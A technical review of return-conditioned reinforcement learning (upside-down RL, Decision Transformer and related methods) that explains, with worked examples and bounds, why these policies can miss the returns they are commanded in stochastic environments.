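# Do return-conditioned policies achieve the return they are asked for?

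## Policies that take a desired return as a command

A return-conditioned policy chooses actions based on the current situation and the total reward the user wants. Engineers use supervised learning to train it to reproduce the actions of an earlier agent, with each action labeled by the total reward that agent went on to collect. At run time, the user supplies a desired total and the policy outputs the sort of action that accompanied such totals in the past, but this training does not guarantee that the user gets the requested total. Upside-down reinforcement learning and the Decision Transformer are the best-known examples.

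### States, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each time step $t$, the environment is in a state $s_t$ and the agent takes an action $a_t$. The agent then receives a reward $r_t$, which is a single number, and the environment moves to a next state drawn from a probability distribution $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$. "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run from start to finish, a trajectory is the record of its states, actions and rewards, and the return is the sum of those rewards.

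Conventional methods look for the policy with the highest expected return, averaged over chance in the environment and in the policy. Many of them use a value function to find it. $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onward under a given policy, and $Q(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the agent first takes action $a$.

In the offline version of the problem, the learner has a fixed set of recorded trajectories and cannot act while it learns. The policy or mixture of policies that produced the trajectories is called the behaviour policy.

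### Upside-down reinforcement learning

$Q$ takes an action as input and outputs an expected return. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed swapping the two. The desired return becomes part of the input, as a command of the form "get so much reward within so much time", and the output is an action.

The training examples come from hindsight. In any stretch of past experience, the agent collected some amount of reward in some number of steps, so its first action in that stretch is a correct demonstration for the command "collect that amount in that many steps". Even an episode with a low return provides correct examples for commands that ask for a low return. Any two points in time mark off a stretch, so one trial of 1,000 steps yields roughly half a million examples.

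Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned the proposal into a working algorithm. Their model, which they call a behaviour function, estimates

$$B(a,s,d^r,d^h)=P\big(A=a \mid R_{d^h}=d^r,\ S=s\big),$$

where $d^r$ is the desired return, $d^h$ is the desired horizon (the number of steps allowed), and $R_{d^h}$ is the reward that actually accrued over those steps. With few states and actions, plain counting would do. Among all recorded stretches that begin in $s$, last $d^h$ steps and total $d^r$, find the fraction that began with action $a$.

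In their toy example, taking action $a_1$ in state $s_0$ gives a reward of 2 and leads to $s_1$, where the only available action gives −1. Taking $a_2$ in $s_0$ gives 1 and ends the episode. The command "2 in one step" therefore selects $a_1$, and "1 in one step" selects $a_2$. But "1 in two steps" selects $a_1$, because 2 − 1 = 1, so the same desired return can require different actions at different horizons. If $a_2$ also gave 2, both actions would satisfy "2 in one step", and the behaviour function would have to spread its probability over them even though the environment is deterministic.

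Counting fails when states are continuous or rarely recur, so Srivastava and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the recorded action from the state and command. They used only stretches that ran to the end of an episode, which suits tasks where the user cares about the final total. Appending the command to the state gave very inconsistent results, because such a network can reach a low training loss while giving the command almost no weight. Results were steadier with designs in which the command multiplies the network's internal signals, which makes it hard to ignore.

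At run time the program starts from an initial command, samples an action, observes the reward, subtracts that reward from the desired return, subtracts one from the horizon, and repeats. Subtracting a negative reward raises the desired return, sometimes beyond anything achievable, so they capped it during evaluation at an estimate of the maximum return. In their experiments the agent also repeatedly gathered new episodes and retrained on the best of them. They note that the finished agent may not reliably obey commands for low returns as a result, since it saw examples of those only early in training.

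Schmidhuber also described a command for more than a given amount of reward. To teach it, the trainer labels a stretch of behavior with a fraction of the reward it earned, such as half, three quarters or seven eighths, and switches on an extra input that marks the number as a lower bound. Most later work used commands for exact amounts.

### The Decision Transformer, step by step

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to offline data and to the transformer, the neural network architecture behind large language models. It treats a trajectory as a sequence to continue, much as a language model continues a text.

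The preparation of the data comes first. For each step of each recorded episode the trainer computes the return-to-go, the sum of rewards from that step to the end:

$$\hat R_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}.$$

An episode with rewards 2, 0 and 5 has returns-to-go of 7, 5 and 5, and it becomes the sequence

$$(7,\ s_1,\ a_1,\ 5,\ s_2,\ a_2,\ 5,\ s_3,\ a_3).$$

The model reads the most recent $K$ steps, which makes $3K$ entries. A mask hides everything later than the entry in hand, so the prediction of $a_t$ can draw on $\hat R_t$, on $s_t$ and on what came before, and on nothing after. For continuous actions the loss is the squared difference between the predicted action $\hat a_k$ and the recorded one,

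$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(a_k-\hat a_k\big)^2,$$

averaged over sequences from the data. For discrete actions it is cross-entropy, which penalises the model for giving the recorded action a low probability. This loss compares actions with actions. At no point in training does anyone command a return, run the policy and check what came back.

The run-time loop goes as follows.

1. The user picks a target return and enters it as the first return-to-go, together with the starting state.
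2. The model outputs an action.
3. The environment produces a reward $r_t$ and a new state.
4. The program sets $\hat R_{t+1}=\hat R_t-r_t$, appends the new entries to the sequence, and goes back to step 2 until the episode ends.

Suppose that the target is 7 and the first action earns 4. The return-to-go falls to 3, and the model then outputs actions that went with a remaining return of 3 in the data. This lets the policy adjust its later behaviour to unexpected early rewards. How well it adjusts depends on whether the remaining return is still within reach and whether the data contain examples of reaching it from that point. The return-to-go at the end of the episode is the amount by which the policy missed its target.

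The return-to-go also changes meaning between training, when it is the return earned over the rest of a recorded trajectory, and run time, when it is the return requested of the policy.

A small demonstration shows why anyone would expect the method to work. Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 random walks of ten steps on a graph with 20 nodes, with a reward of −1 for every step away from a goal node, so that a high return means a short path. The trained model, steered towards high returns, found paths nearly as short as the shortest possible ones. In 15.8% of cases it had stitched together a path that no training walk contained. (Here the model proposed its own returns-to-go, and a formula tilted the choice towards short paths. In the main experiments a person set the target.)

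For the simulated robots, "Decision Transformer" mostly set the target return at expert-level performance. For the Atari games, it used either the highest return in the dataset or about five times that figure. Since no one would expect a policy to achieve exactly five times the best recorded return, these choices suggest that the target was meant to push performance up, and that accuracy at moderate targets was a secondary question.

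### Variations on the recipe

Later and parallel methods change what the number stands for, what happens to it during the episode, or what kind of network reads it.

*Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019) presented much the same scheme as the upside-down work at about the same time. One version conditions on the return and draws a single target for the whole episode, without subtracting rewards as they are received. Srivastava and colleagues objected that this makes training and use inconsistent. Suppose a task pays 1 per step for 100 steps. In the training data, the state at step 91 has the label 10, since ten steps remain. At run time the policy would reach that state with the label still at 100, a combination that never occurs in the training data. The objection looks right for tasks where reward accumulates steadily, and it explains why it matters that the Decision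 Transformer subtracts each reward from its target.

The other version replaces the return with the advantage, $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average from the same state. It did better than the return version on all of the paper's main benchmark tasks, but it requires a learned value function again. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) reports that naively trained advantage-conditioned policies still often produce actions with a lower advantage than requested.

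Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS*, short for reinforcement learning via supervised learning, put the whole family under one objective:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{\tau}\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t,\omega)\big].$$

Here $\tau$ runs over recorded trajectories and $\omega$ is any outcome that followed step $t$ in that trajectory. The outcome can be a state the agent later visited, which makes the command a goal, or the average reward per step over the rest of the episode. The policy is an ordinary network with two hidden layers that takes the current state as input but no history. On simulated walking and running tasks, the reward-conditioned version averaged 54.7 and the Decision Transformer 57.0, on a scale where 100 is expert performance, so the transformer is not essential. The choice of outcome made a far bigger difference in a set of maze tasks,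 where commanding a location scored 53.5 on average and commanding a reward scored 25.6.

In *Online Decision Transformer*, Zheng, Zhang and Grover (2022) keep training the policy on new episodes after its offline training. Their model outputs a probability distribution over actions, and a constraint keeps the randomness of that distribution above a minimum so that the policy keeps exploring. They collect new episodes by commanding twice the expert's return, then relabel each episode with the return it actually achieved before training on it.

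### What "reliable" can mean

Here $g$ is the target return and $G$ is the return that an episode achieves. The claim that a policy "achieves the return it is asked for" may mean any of three things.

The strongest claim is that the policy achieves the target return in every episode, so $G=g$. A weaker claim is that it achieves the target on average, $\mathbb{E}[G\mid g]=g$, which allows individual returns to differ from $g$ as long as the errors average to zero. The weakest claim is that a higher $g$ produces a higher average return, whether or not that average equals $g$. Over a given range of targets, each claim implies the weaker ones, but not the reverse.

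*Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) measures the miss by the absolute tracking error,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|\,R^{\text{target}}-\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\,\right|\,\right],$$

where $R^{\text{target}}$ is the $g$ above and the sum is $G$. The absolute value sits inside the expectation, so an overshoot in one episode cannot pay for a shortfall in another.

Suppose that a user commands a return of 50, and the policy produces 0 in half of the episodes and 100 in the other half. The average is exactly 50. Every single episode misses by 50, and the absolute tracking error is 50. A second policy returns 45 every time. It is wrong on average, by 5, and its tracking error is also only 5. Judged by averages the first policy is perfect and the second is biased. Judged by episodes the second is ten times better. In general

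$$\big|\,g-\mathbb{E}[G]\,\big|\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,g-G\,\big|,$$

so a small tracking error guarantees a nearly correct average, while a correct average guarantees nothing about the tracking error.

Checking only that higher targets produce higher returns is an even weaker test. A policy that always achieves half the target return would show a perfect correlation between target and result, but it would miss every target except zero. Emmons and colleagues found something similar in one walking task, where a target of 100 gave a return of about 70 and a target of 110 gave about 105.

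Srivastava and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.98 between desired and obtained returns for one agent, where each obtained return is a mean over 100 episodes. Chen and colleagues also plot averages and call them highly correlated with the targets. These results suggest that asking for a higher return tends to produce a higher average return and, where the averages equal the targets, that the policy achieves the desired return on average. They cannot show that it does so in every episode, because averaging hides the variation between episodes. Di Ventura, Ashley and colleagues (2025), in *Upside Down Reinforcement Learning with Policy Generators*, explicitly aim at the average. They train a network that turns a desired expected return into the weights of a whole policy, and they test it by the mean return over ten episodes.

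Which claim a user needs depends on how they use the policy. Someone who only wants the best available performance needs higher commands to produce higher returns, and only near the top of the range. Someone who commands a moderate return because more would do harm needs at least the average return to match the command. If even a single overshoot would do harm, they need the return to be close to the command in every episode. That may be impossible. For example, if a coin toss alone decides whether an episode's return is 0 or 100, no policy can achieve 50 in any episode.

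The training procedure does not exactly match any of the three. It labels each past action with the return that episode actually earned, whereas a value function would supply an expected return. The difference doesn't matter in a deterministic environment, because the same actions from the same start always earn the same return. In a stochastic environment, however, the episodes that earned $g$ include some that did so by luck, and the policy learns to copy those too. Schmidhuber recognized the problem in 2019 and suggested that commands in such environments name an expected reward instead. Early benchmarks were unlikely to reveal the problem because, as *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) points out, researchers had tested offline methods mainly on tasks that were deterministic or nearly so.

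## Why lucky episodes mislead the policy

A return-conditioned policy can miss its target for ordinary reasons, such as too little data or a network that fits the data badly. Luck is a separate problem that remains even when the data are unlimited and the network fits them exactly. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) derived the policy that results under those conditions in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*

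### What perfect training produces

Let $\beta(a\mid s)$ be the probability that the behaviour policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. Let $P_\beta(g\mid s,a)$ be the probability that an episode collects exactly $g$ from $s$ onward if it begins with $a$ and the behaviour policy makes every later choice. Training fits the probability of an action given the state and the return, and Bayes' rule rewrites that probability as

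$$\pi(a\mid s,g)=\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(g\mid s,a)}{P_\beta(g\mid s)}.$$

The denominator, the overall chance of collecting $g$ from $s$, is the same for every action. The actions' relative probabilities therefore depend only on how often the behaviour policy took each one and how often $g$ followed when it did.

An action that never occurs in the data therefore keeps a probability of zero, however good it might be. The formula also doesn't include an action's average return. Suppose the behaviour policy chose two actions equally often, and each leads to a return of exactly 10 in one episode out of five. In the other four episodes, one action returns 9 and the other returns −1,000. Given a command of 10, the perfectly trained policy picks each action half of the time.

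### Why replay works in a deterministic environment

This matters little in a deterministic environment, where repeating an episode's actions always earns the same return. The conditioned policy may follow one recorded episode and then switch to another at a state they share, but this does no harm because it chooses each action based on the return still needed. If the target is 7 and the first action earns a reward of 2, the policy next gives weight only to actions that some episode followed to a further return of exactly 5. At the last step, it gives weight only to actions whose reward is exactly what remains.

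The algebra is short. If $a_1$ always pays $r_1$ and leads to $s_2$, then $P_\beta(g\mid s_1,a_1)=P_\beta(g-r_1\mid s_2)$. (The state here includes the time step.) When we multiply the policy's action probabilities along a trajectory, each numerator cancels the next denominator. A trajectory with return $g$ ends up with probability

$$\frac{\prod_t \beta(a_t\mid s_t)}{P_\beta(g\mid s_1)},$$

and every other trajectory has probability zero. This is exactly how often each trajectory occurs among the recorded episodes that earned $g$. The starting state may still vary at random, as Brandfonbrener and colleagues note, since the policy observes it before it acts.

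The cancellation fails once an action can lead to more than one result. Among the episodes that earned $g$, the transitions have probabilities of their own:

$$P(s',r\mid s,a,g)=P(s',r\mid s,a)\,\frac{P_\beta(g-r\mid s')}{P_\beta(g\mid s,a)}.$$

The fraction is above one for transitions that made $g$ more likely and below one for those that made it less likely. At run time the policy reproduces the actions of the selected episodes, but the environment samples transitions from the ordinary $P(s',r\mid s,a)$. For a perfectly trained policy, this difference in transition probabilities causes all of the error.

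### The gambling example

*You Can't Count on Luck* contains an environment small enough to work through by hand. Each episode is one choice among three actions, and the behaviour policy picks each a third of the time.

| Action | Payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes gamble ($a_0$) | 5 or −15, equally likely | −5 |
| Low-stakes gamble ($a_1$) | 1 or −6, equally likely | −2.5 |
| Safe action ($a_2$) | always 1 | 1 |

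A hypothetical dataset contains 600 episodes, 200 for each of three actions. The high-stakes gamble returns 5 in half of its episodes and −15 in the other half. The low-stakes gamble returns 1 in half and −6 in the other half. The safe action returns 1 every time.

Now the user commands a return of 1. In the data, 300 episodes returned 1, of which 100 came from the low-stakes gamble and 200 from the safe action. The formula gives the same shares:

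$$\pi(a_1\mid 1)=\frac{\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12}{\tfrac12}=\frac13,\qquad \pi(a_2\mid 1)=\frac{\tfrac13\cdot 1}{\tfrac12}=\frac23.$$

The policy therefore gambles in a third of its episodes, and its average return is

$$\tfrac13\,(-2.5)+\tfrac23\,(1)\approx-0.17.$$

The user asked for 1, an action that guarantees 1 was available, and the policy loses money on average.

A command of 5, the highest prize, gives a worse result. All 100 episodes that returned 5 came from the high-stakes gamble, so the policy always takes that gamble and averages −5. Choosing at random, as the behaviour policy did, averages about −2.17.

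The payoffs also give the chance of hitting each target exactly and the absolute tracking error.

| Target return | What the policy does | Average return | Chance of hitting the target | Absolute tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | always the high-stakes gamble | −5 | 1/2 | 10 |
| −6 | always the low-stakes gamble | −2.5 | 1/2 | 3.5 |
| 1 | low-stakes gamble 1/3, safe action 2/3 | −0.17 | 5/6 | 1.17 |
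| 5 | always the high-stakes gamble | −5 | 1/2 | 10 |

The policy behaves identically whether it is asked for a return of 5 or −15. It is not reliable even in the weakest sense, that a higher target brings a higher average return, because raising the target from 1 to 5 does not raise the average.

A trained network's average return was close to the calculated one. Trained on 100,000 steps of random play, the return-conditioned agent in *You Can't Count on Luck* averaged at best −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.24 over three training runs. Conservative Q-learning, a method that estimates expected returns and lowers its estimates for actions that are rare in the data, found the safe action and scored 1.0.

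The damage from lucky wins depends on how often the behaviour policy gambled. If it had taken the low-stakes gamble in 90% of episodes and the safe action in 10%, a return-conditioned policy given a command of 1 would gamble nine times out of eleven and average −1.86. If the behaviour policy had gambled in only 1% of episodes and taken the safe action in the rest, the average would be about 0.98.

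The environment doesn't have to be very random either. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example with two actions that each return either 1 or 0. Suppose the good action returns 1 in 99% of episodes, but the behaviour policy takes it only 1% of the time. The bad action returns 1 in 1% of episodes and is taken the other 99% of the time. In 10,000 episodes, 99 return 1 after the good action and 99 return 1 after the bad one. A policy asked for 1 therefore takes each action half the time and averages 0.5, while the good action alone averages 0.99. The only other return in the data is 0, and a policy asked for 0 almost always takes the bad action. So choosing a different target doesn't solve the problem here, even though each action has its usual result 99% of the time.

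In a sense, the command of 5 did succeed. Only the high-stakes gamble can return 5, so a user who wants exactly 5 and is indifferent to everything else can't do better than a 1/2 chance, up from 1/6 under the behaviour policy. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) traces failures of this kind to a mismatch between the criterion used to select successful episodes and the objective by which people then judge the policy. This seems right for the command of 5, but it only partly explains the failure for the command of 1. There, the policy raises the chance of a return of 1 from 1/2 to 5/6, but the safe action achieves that return every time.

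### Why more data does not help

More data and a larger network don't fix this, because they only help the policy match the conditional distribution more closely, and that distribution is the problem. With 600 episodes, the shares of risky and safe actions among those that returned 1 might differ slightly from one third and two thirds. Using 600 million episodes would remove that error, but one third and two thirds are the shares that produce −0.17. *You Can't Count on Luck* varied the amount of training data and found that the return-conditioned agent did not improve as the dataset grew.

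The dataset includes the losing gambles, 100 of them in the small version, labelled −6. But the policy's response to a command of 1 depends only on episodes labelled 1, and every low-stakes gamble with that label won. A method that averages the payoffs of each action counts both the wins and the losses, which gives −2.5 for this gamble. Labelling the episodes with such averages would also solve the problem in this environment.

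### Conditioning is not intervening

Selecting episodes by their return selects for both good actions and good luck. In the gambling data, half of all low-stakes gambles win, but in the episodes that returned 1, all of them do. The policy can copy the decision to gamble but can't control whether the gamble wins.

The underlying mistake is causal, and it is older and more general than return conditioning. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the right box every time, and a model learns from the record of what the expert did and found. In that record, the opened box always contains the prize. When the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with probability one, although the correct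 probability is one half.

The expert's choice carried information about the location of the prize, and the model's own choice carries none. Ortega and colleagues call the resulting error a delusion. The correct calculation treats the action as an intervention, which causal theory writes with the operator $do$:

$$P(\text{prize}\mid a)=1,\qquad P(\text{prize}\mid do(a))=\tfrac12.$$

The left-hand quantity describes what a spectator should expect after watching the expert choose $a$, while the right-hand one describes what someone who lacks the expert's knowledge should expect after choosing $a$ themselves.

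They briefly extend the point to policies that condition on a goal or a return. Choosing a target return is an action, so it provides no evidence about hidden facts in the environment, but conditioning treats it as evidence. In the gambling example, an episode that took the low-stakes gamble and returned 1 must have won the gamble, but asking the policy for a return of 1 doesn't change the odds. The source of the misleading information differs slightly between the two examples. The expert knew the prize's location beforehand, whereas nobody knew how the gamble would turn out, and its outcome entered the label because the trainer computed the return afterwards.

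Policies that read their own history, as the Decision Transformer does, can also exhibit the original form of the delusion, which arises when the data came from someone who could observe more than the policy can. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) studies a slot machine with five arms, one of which pays out three quarters of the time and the others one quarter. The expert knows which arm is special and pulls it with probability 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.1. An imitator that learns from the expert's records picks its first arm at random and then tends to keep pulling it.

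One losing pull shows why. Before the pull, each arm has a 1/5 chance of being the special one. The loss alone should lower the pulled arm's chance to 1/13. But the imitator's network also treats the pull as evidence, because in the training data a pull is six times as likely on the special arm. The loss divides the odds by three and the pull multiplies them by six, so the chance rises to 1/3. After losing, the imitator is more likely to pull the same arm again. Ortega and colleagues add that the effect is weaker when the observations are rich enough to reveal the hidden fact, because the policy's own actions then provide little further evidence.

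Nor does the problem depend on commanding an exact number. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes the same optimism in "control as inference", an approach that works out which actions are probable given that an episode was optimal. With exact inference, an action that leads to an uncertain next state $s'$ gets the score

$$r(s,a)+\tau\log\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\exp(V(s')/\tau)\big],$$

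where $V(s')$ is the score of that next state and $\tau$ sets how sharply the method favours high rewards. Applied to the gambling example with $\tau=1$, after subtracting 5 from every payoff because the method needs rewards of zero or less, the high-stakes gamble pays 0 or −20 and the safe action pays −4. The gamble's true average is −10, but its score is about −0.69, so it beats the safe action comfortably. The usual correction holds the transition probabilities at their true values and lets only the action probabilities change.

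### Luck partway through an episode

The gambling example ends after one action, so the policy never has to respond to a win or a loss. In longer tasks, early luck changes the return-to-go, which changes the policy's later actions.

Suppose the user commands 100 over ten steps and the behaviour policy usually collects about 10 per step. A windfall of 40 on the first step leaves a return-to-go of 60 for nine steps. That is below the usual pace, so the policy shifts towards the actions of episodes that did poorly from that point. This is right if the user wants exactly 100, but a user who wants as much as possible loses the benefit of the windfall. If the first step instead brings a loss of 30, the return-to-go rises to 130, and the policy copies the few episodes that collected 130 in nine steps. If those episodes recovered by skill, the policy performs better than usual. If they recovered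 by luck, it copies the gambles that happened to succeed, and an action that the behaviour policy almost never took can become the usual choice. If no recorded episode recovered, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and the policy's behaviour depends on how the network extrapolates.

The return-to-go also reflects luck only when a reward arrives. If an agent slips by bad luck to the edge of a cliff but has not yet lost any reward, its return-to-go is the same as it would have been without the slip. The policy can respond to the new state, but the command may now be far harder to meet.

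*ACT* (2023) includes a test called CliffWalking. The agent starts in the lower left corner of a grid, receives a reward of −1 for each move, and receives a reward of 10 for reaching a treasure in the lower right corner. Moving right from the start has the highest return-to-go in the data because this risky route occasionally worked by luck. The Decision Transformer keeps moving right.

The luck can also come from another player. In the Connect Four test of *You Can't Count on Luck*, the opponent has a 20% chance of never playing in the rightmost column. Recorded games that the agent won by exploiting this gap are labeled as wins, just like games it won by sound play. The return-conditioned agent sometimes tries to exploit the gap when it isn't there, and its best average score was 0.8 out of a possible 1.0. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling*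 (2025) notes more generally that a high return in such data may reflect a weak opponent rather than a good policy.

### Pricing under random demand

These examples pair lucky results with bad actions by design. Rawat ran a comparison in which chance affects every step but is less misleading. A retailer has 30 units of perishable stock and sets a price from 1 to 10 in each of 20 periods. The number of units customers want is random. Its average falls as the price rises and also depends on the current demand level, which changes randomly among four levels. Each unit left at the end costs 2. The data were 500 episodes from a sensible but noisy pricing policy that charged more when demand was strong, and the return-conditioned methods received a target return of about 184.

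The best possible policy averaged 192.4. The simple return-conditioned network, like the one Emmons and colleagues used, averaged 186.6 (97.0% of the best possible), and the Decision Transformer averaged 185.3 (96.3%). Behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions and receives no command, averaged 186.3 (96.8%). Conservative Q-learning reached 92.6%.

Luck clearly did little harm here. Rawat attributes this to the near-optimal behaviour policy and the short horizon. It probably also helped that good and bad sales partly cancel over 20 periods, and that no price resembles the high-stakes gamble. Both return-conditioned averages are within 3 of the target, but behaviour cloning came just as close without a target, so this is weak evidence of return tracking. The gap between the simple network and behaviour cloning is about the size of the standard errors, so it is hard to say that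 the command added anything.

When 90% of the pricing in the data was random, both return-conditioned methods fell to 86% of the optimum. Behaviour cloning stayed between 95% and 97% because it could still pick out the most common price for each situation. Rawat attributes the drop to having less data for the commanded return. Selection for luck would also produce a drop, since a retailer who sets prices almost at random needs unusually keen customers to reach 184, so we can't distinguish the two explanations from this comparison.

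## When return conditioning provably works

Luck ruined the return-conditioned policy in the gambling example but did little harm in the pricing example. Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that a perfectly trained policy comes close to its target return if the environment is almost deterministic and the behaviour policy earned that return often enough. These conditions are hard to meet for long episodes and ambitious targets.

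### The theorem

Suppose an episode has $H$ steps and every reward lies between 0 and 1, so no return exceeds $H$. As before, $g$ is the target return and $G$ is the return the policy achieves. The theorem needs three assumptions.

1. **Return coverage.** From every starting state, the behaviour policy earns exactly $g$ with probability at least $\alpha$.
2. **Near-determinism.** Each action in each state has a usual reward and a usual next state, and the probability of anything else is at most $\varepsilon$. The starting state may be as random as it likes.
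3. **Consistency.** The return-to-go falls by exactly the reward received at each step, as it does in the Decision Transformer's run-time loop.

A policy trained perfectly on unlimited data then satisfies

$$g-\mathbb{E}[G\mid g]\ \le\ \varepsilon\left(\frac1\alpha+2\right)H^2.$$

In a fully deterministic environment, $\varepsilon$ is zero, so the policy's expected return is at least the target, however rare that return was in the data. If the target is the best achievable return, the policy is optimal.

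The ratio $\varepsilon/\alpha$ measures how much luck can distort the training examples. Unusual transitions occur in at most a fraction $\varepsilon H$ of all recorded episodes. The policy's response to the command $g$ depends only on the fraction $\alpha$ of episodes that earned $g$. In the worst case, all the unusual episodes are among these, so up to a fraction $\varepsilon H/\alpha$ of them may have earned $g$ by luck.

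| $\varepsilon$ | $\alpha$ | $H$ | Bound on the shortfall | Largest possible return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 10 | 1.2 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 10 | 10.2 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 100 | 120 | 100 |
| 0.00001 | 0.1 | 100 | 1.2 | 100 |

If one transition in a thousand is unusual and the behaviour policy achieved the target return in a tenth of its episodes, the bound is informative at ten steps. At a hundred steps it is uninformative, because it allows a shortfall of 120 when no return exceeds 100. A policy can't fall short by more than its target, so the bound becomes uninformative at 84 steps for a target near the maximum return and at 42 steps for a target of half the maximum.

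Return coverage also tends to shrink as episodes get longer. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, and at each step the behaviour policy chooses at random between a reward of 0 and a reward of 1. It earns a return of exactly 50 in about 8% of episodes, exactly 70 in about one in 43,000, and exactly 90 in about one in $7\times10^{16}$. Moderate returns are much better covered than extreme ones here only because the behaviour policy is itself moderate. Data from an expert might lack moderate returns.

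A policy can still succeed when the bound guarantees nothing. In the pricing example, demand was random in every period, which violates near-determinism, but the return-conditioned policies' average return was within 3 of the target.

### Does the theorem cover overshooting?

As stated, the theorem limits how far the average return can fall below the target, but not how far it can exceed it. A policy that earned 100 whenever the user asked for 50 would satisfy the inequality, with a shortfall of −50. This doesn't matter if the user wants as much reward as possible, but it is dangerous if the agent is supposed to stop at 50 because more would do harm.

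The proof, however, covers both directions. It compares the real environment with an imaginary one that always makes the usual transition, so each sequence of actions has a single "usual return".

The real and imaginary episodes can differ only if some transition is unusual, which happens with probability at most $\varepsilon H$. If they do differ, their returns differ by at most $H$, so this contributes at most $\varepsilon H^2$.

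What remains is the chance that the policy picks a sequence of actions whose usual return is not $g$. In a deterministic environment this chance is zero, by the cancellation described in the previous section. A little randomness spoils the cancellation slightly, by at most $\varepsilon(1/\alpha+1)$ per step. The policy therefore picks a wrong sequence with probability at most $\varepsilon H(1/\alpha+1)$, and a wrong sequence misses by at most $H$. The two contributions add up to the bound. (The printed proof bounds the probability of each action sequence separately. The errors have to be added up over all sequences, and doing that at each step gives the same result.)

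Nothing in this argument depends on the direction of the miss. A sequence counts as wrong if its usual return differs from $g$, whether it is higher or lower. The same steps therefore prove two stronger statements,

$$\mathbb{E}\,|g-G|\ \le\ \varepsilon\left(\frac1\alpha+2\right)H^2
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
P(G\neq g)\ \le\ \varepsilon\left(\frac1\alpha+2\right)H.$$

The left-hand bound is on the absolute tracking error. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, $\alpha=0.1$ and $H=10$, the policy hits its target exactly in at least 88% of episodes.

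This result is useful to a user who fears overshooting, but it limits only how often the policy misses. The proof assumes that any miss may be as large as the whole range of returns, so a 12% bound on the chance of missing offers little reassurance if one large overshoot would be a disaster.

### Three examples with almost no randomness

Brandfonbrener and colleagues use three one-step environments to show that the ratio $\varepsilon/\alpha$ can't be removed from the bound. Take $\varepsilon=0.01$ in each.

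In the simplest case, there is only one action, which gives a return of 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. If the user asks for a return of 1, the policy averages 0.01 and so falls short by 0.99 on average. No method could average more, because there is no other action to choose.

The next environment has two actions, which the behaviour policy takes equally often. One always gives a reward of 0.99, and the other gives 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0. Only the second action ever returns exactly 1, so a policy commanded to return 1 always takes it and averages 0.01. A policy commanded to return 0.99 always takes the first action and gets 0.99, so raising the command by 0.01 lowers the average return by 0.98.

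No such fix exists for the last environment in the previous section, where the behaviour policy rarely took the good action and a command of 1 produced an even split.

| Environment | Target | Return coverage | Bound | Actual average miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action | 1 | 0.01 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| Reliable or unreliable action | 1 | 0.005 | 2.02 | 0.99 |
| Reliable or unreliable action | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0 |
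| Good action rarely taken | 1 | 0.0198 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Good action rarely taken | 0 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

In the fourth row, the policy misses by nearly as much as the bound allows. In the last row, "no target repairs the policy" means that no target makes it earn much. A user who wanted a return of 0 would still get it in 99% of episodes, because in almost all the data the bad action is taken and returns 0. So return conditioning can track a particular target quite well even in an environment where it has no hope of maximising the return.

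All three examples last one step, so they say nothing about whether the factor $H^2$ is necessary.

### Continuous rewards, and targets for cost

If rewards can take any value on a continuous scale, the behaviour policy earns *exactly* 50 with probability zero. Then $\alpha=0$ and the theorem is useless. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the probability of the exact return with a probability density, that is, the probability per unit of return near the target. If the usual reward itself is free of noise, their bound reads

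$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[G\mid g]-g\,\big|\ \le\ \frac{2\,\bar C\,H^2\,\varepsilon}{\eta},$$

where $\eta$ is the density of the target return at the start of the episode, and $\bar C$ is the highest density that the target return has at any point in any episode (or 1, if that is larger). Further terms allow for small noise in every reward. This result is explicitly two-sided, but it concerns the average return and not the return of each episode.

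Overshooting matters as well as undershooting because these policies receive one target for reward and another for safety cost, such as a penalty for entering a forbidden area. The cost target is a ceiling, so exceeding it is the failure that matters. In two of nine simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 20, a Decision Transformer conditioned on that limit exceeded it, reaching 2.2 times the limit in the worse case.

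Wachi and colleagues show that, with $n$ recorded episodes, the achieved average equals the target plus a small systematic error and a random error of order $H^2/\sqrt n$. Under mild conditions, the random error varies smoothly with the target, so a few measurements are enough to estimate how the achieved cost depends on the commanded cost, and the user can then adjust the command to compensate. Their method starts from a target known to be safe and cautiously tries targets further away. It kept the average cost below the limit on all nine tasks. Calibrating the command this way requires running the policy in the real environment, and it can't help if no target produces the desired result.

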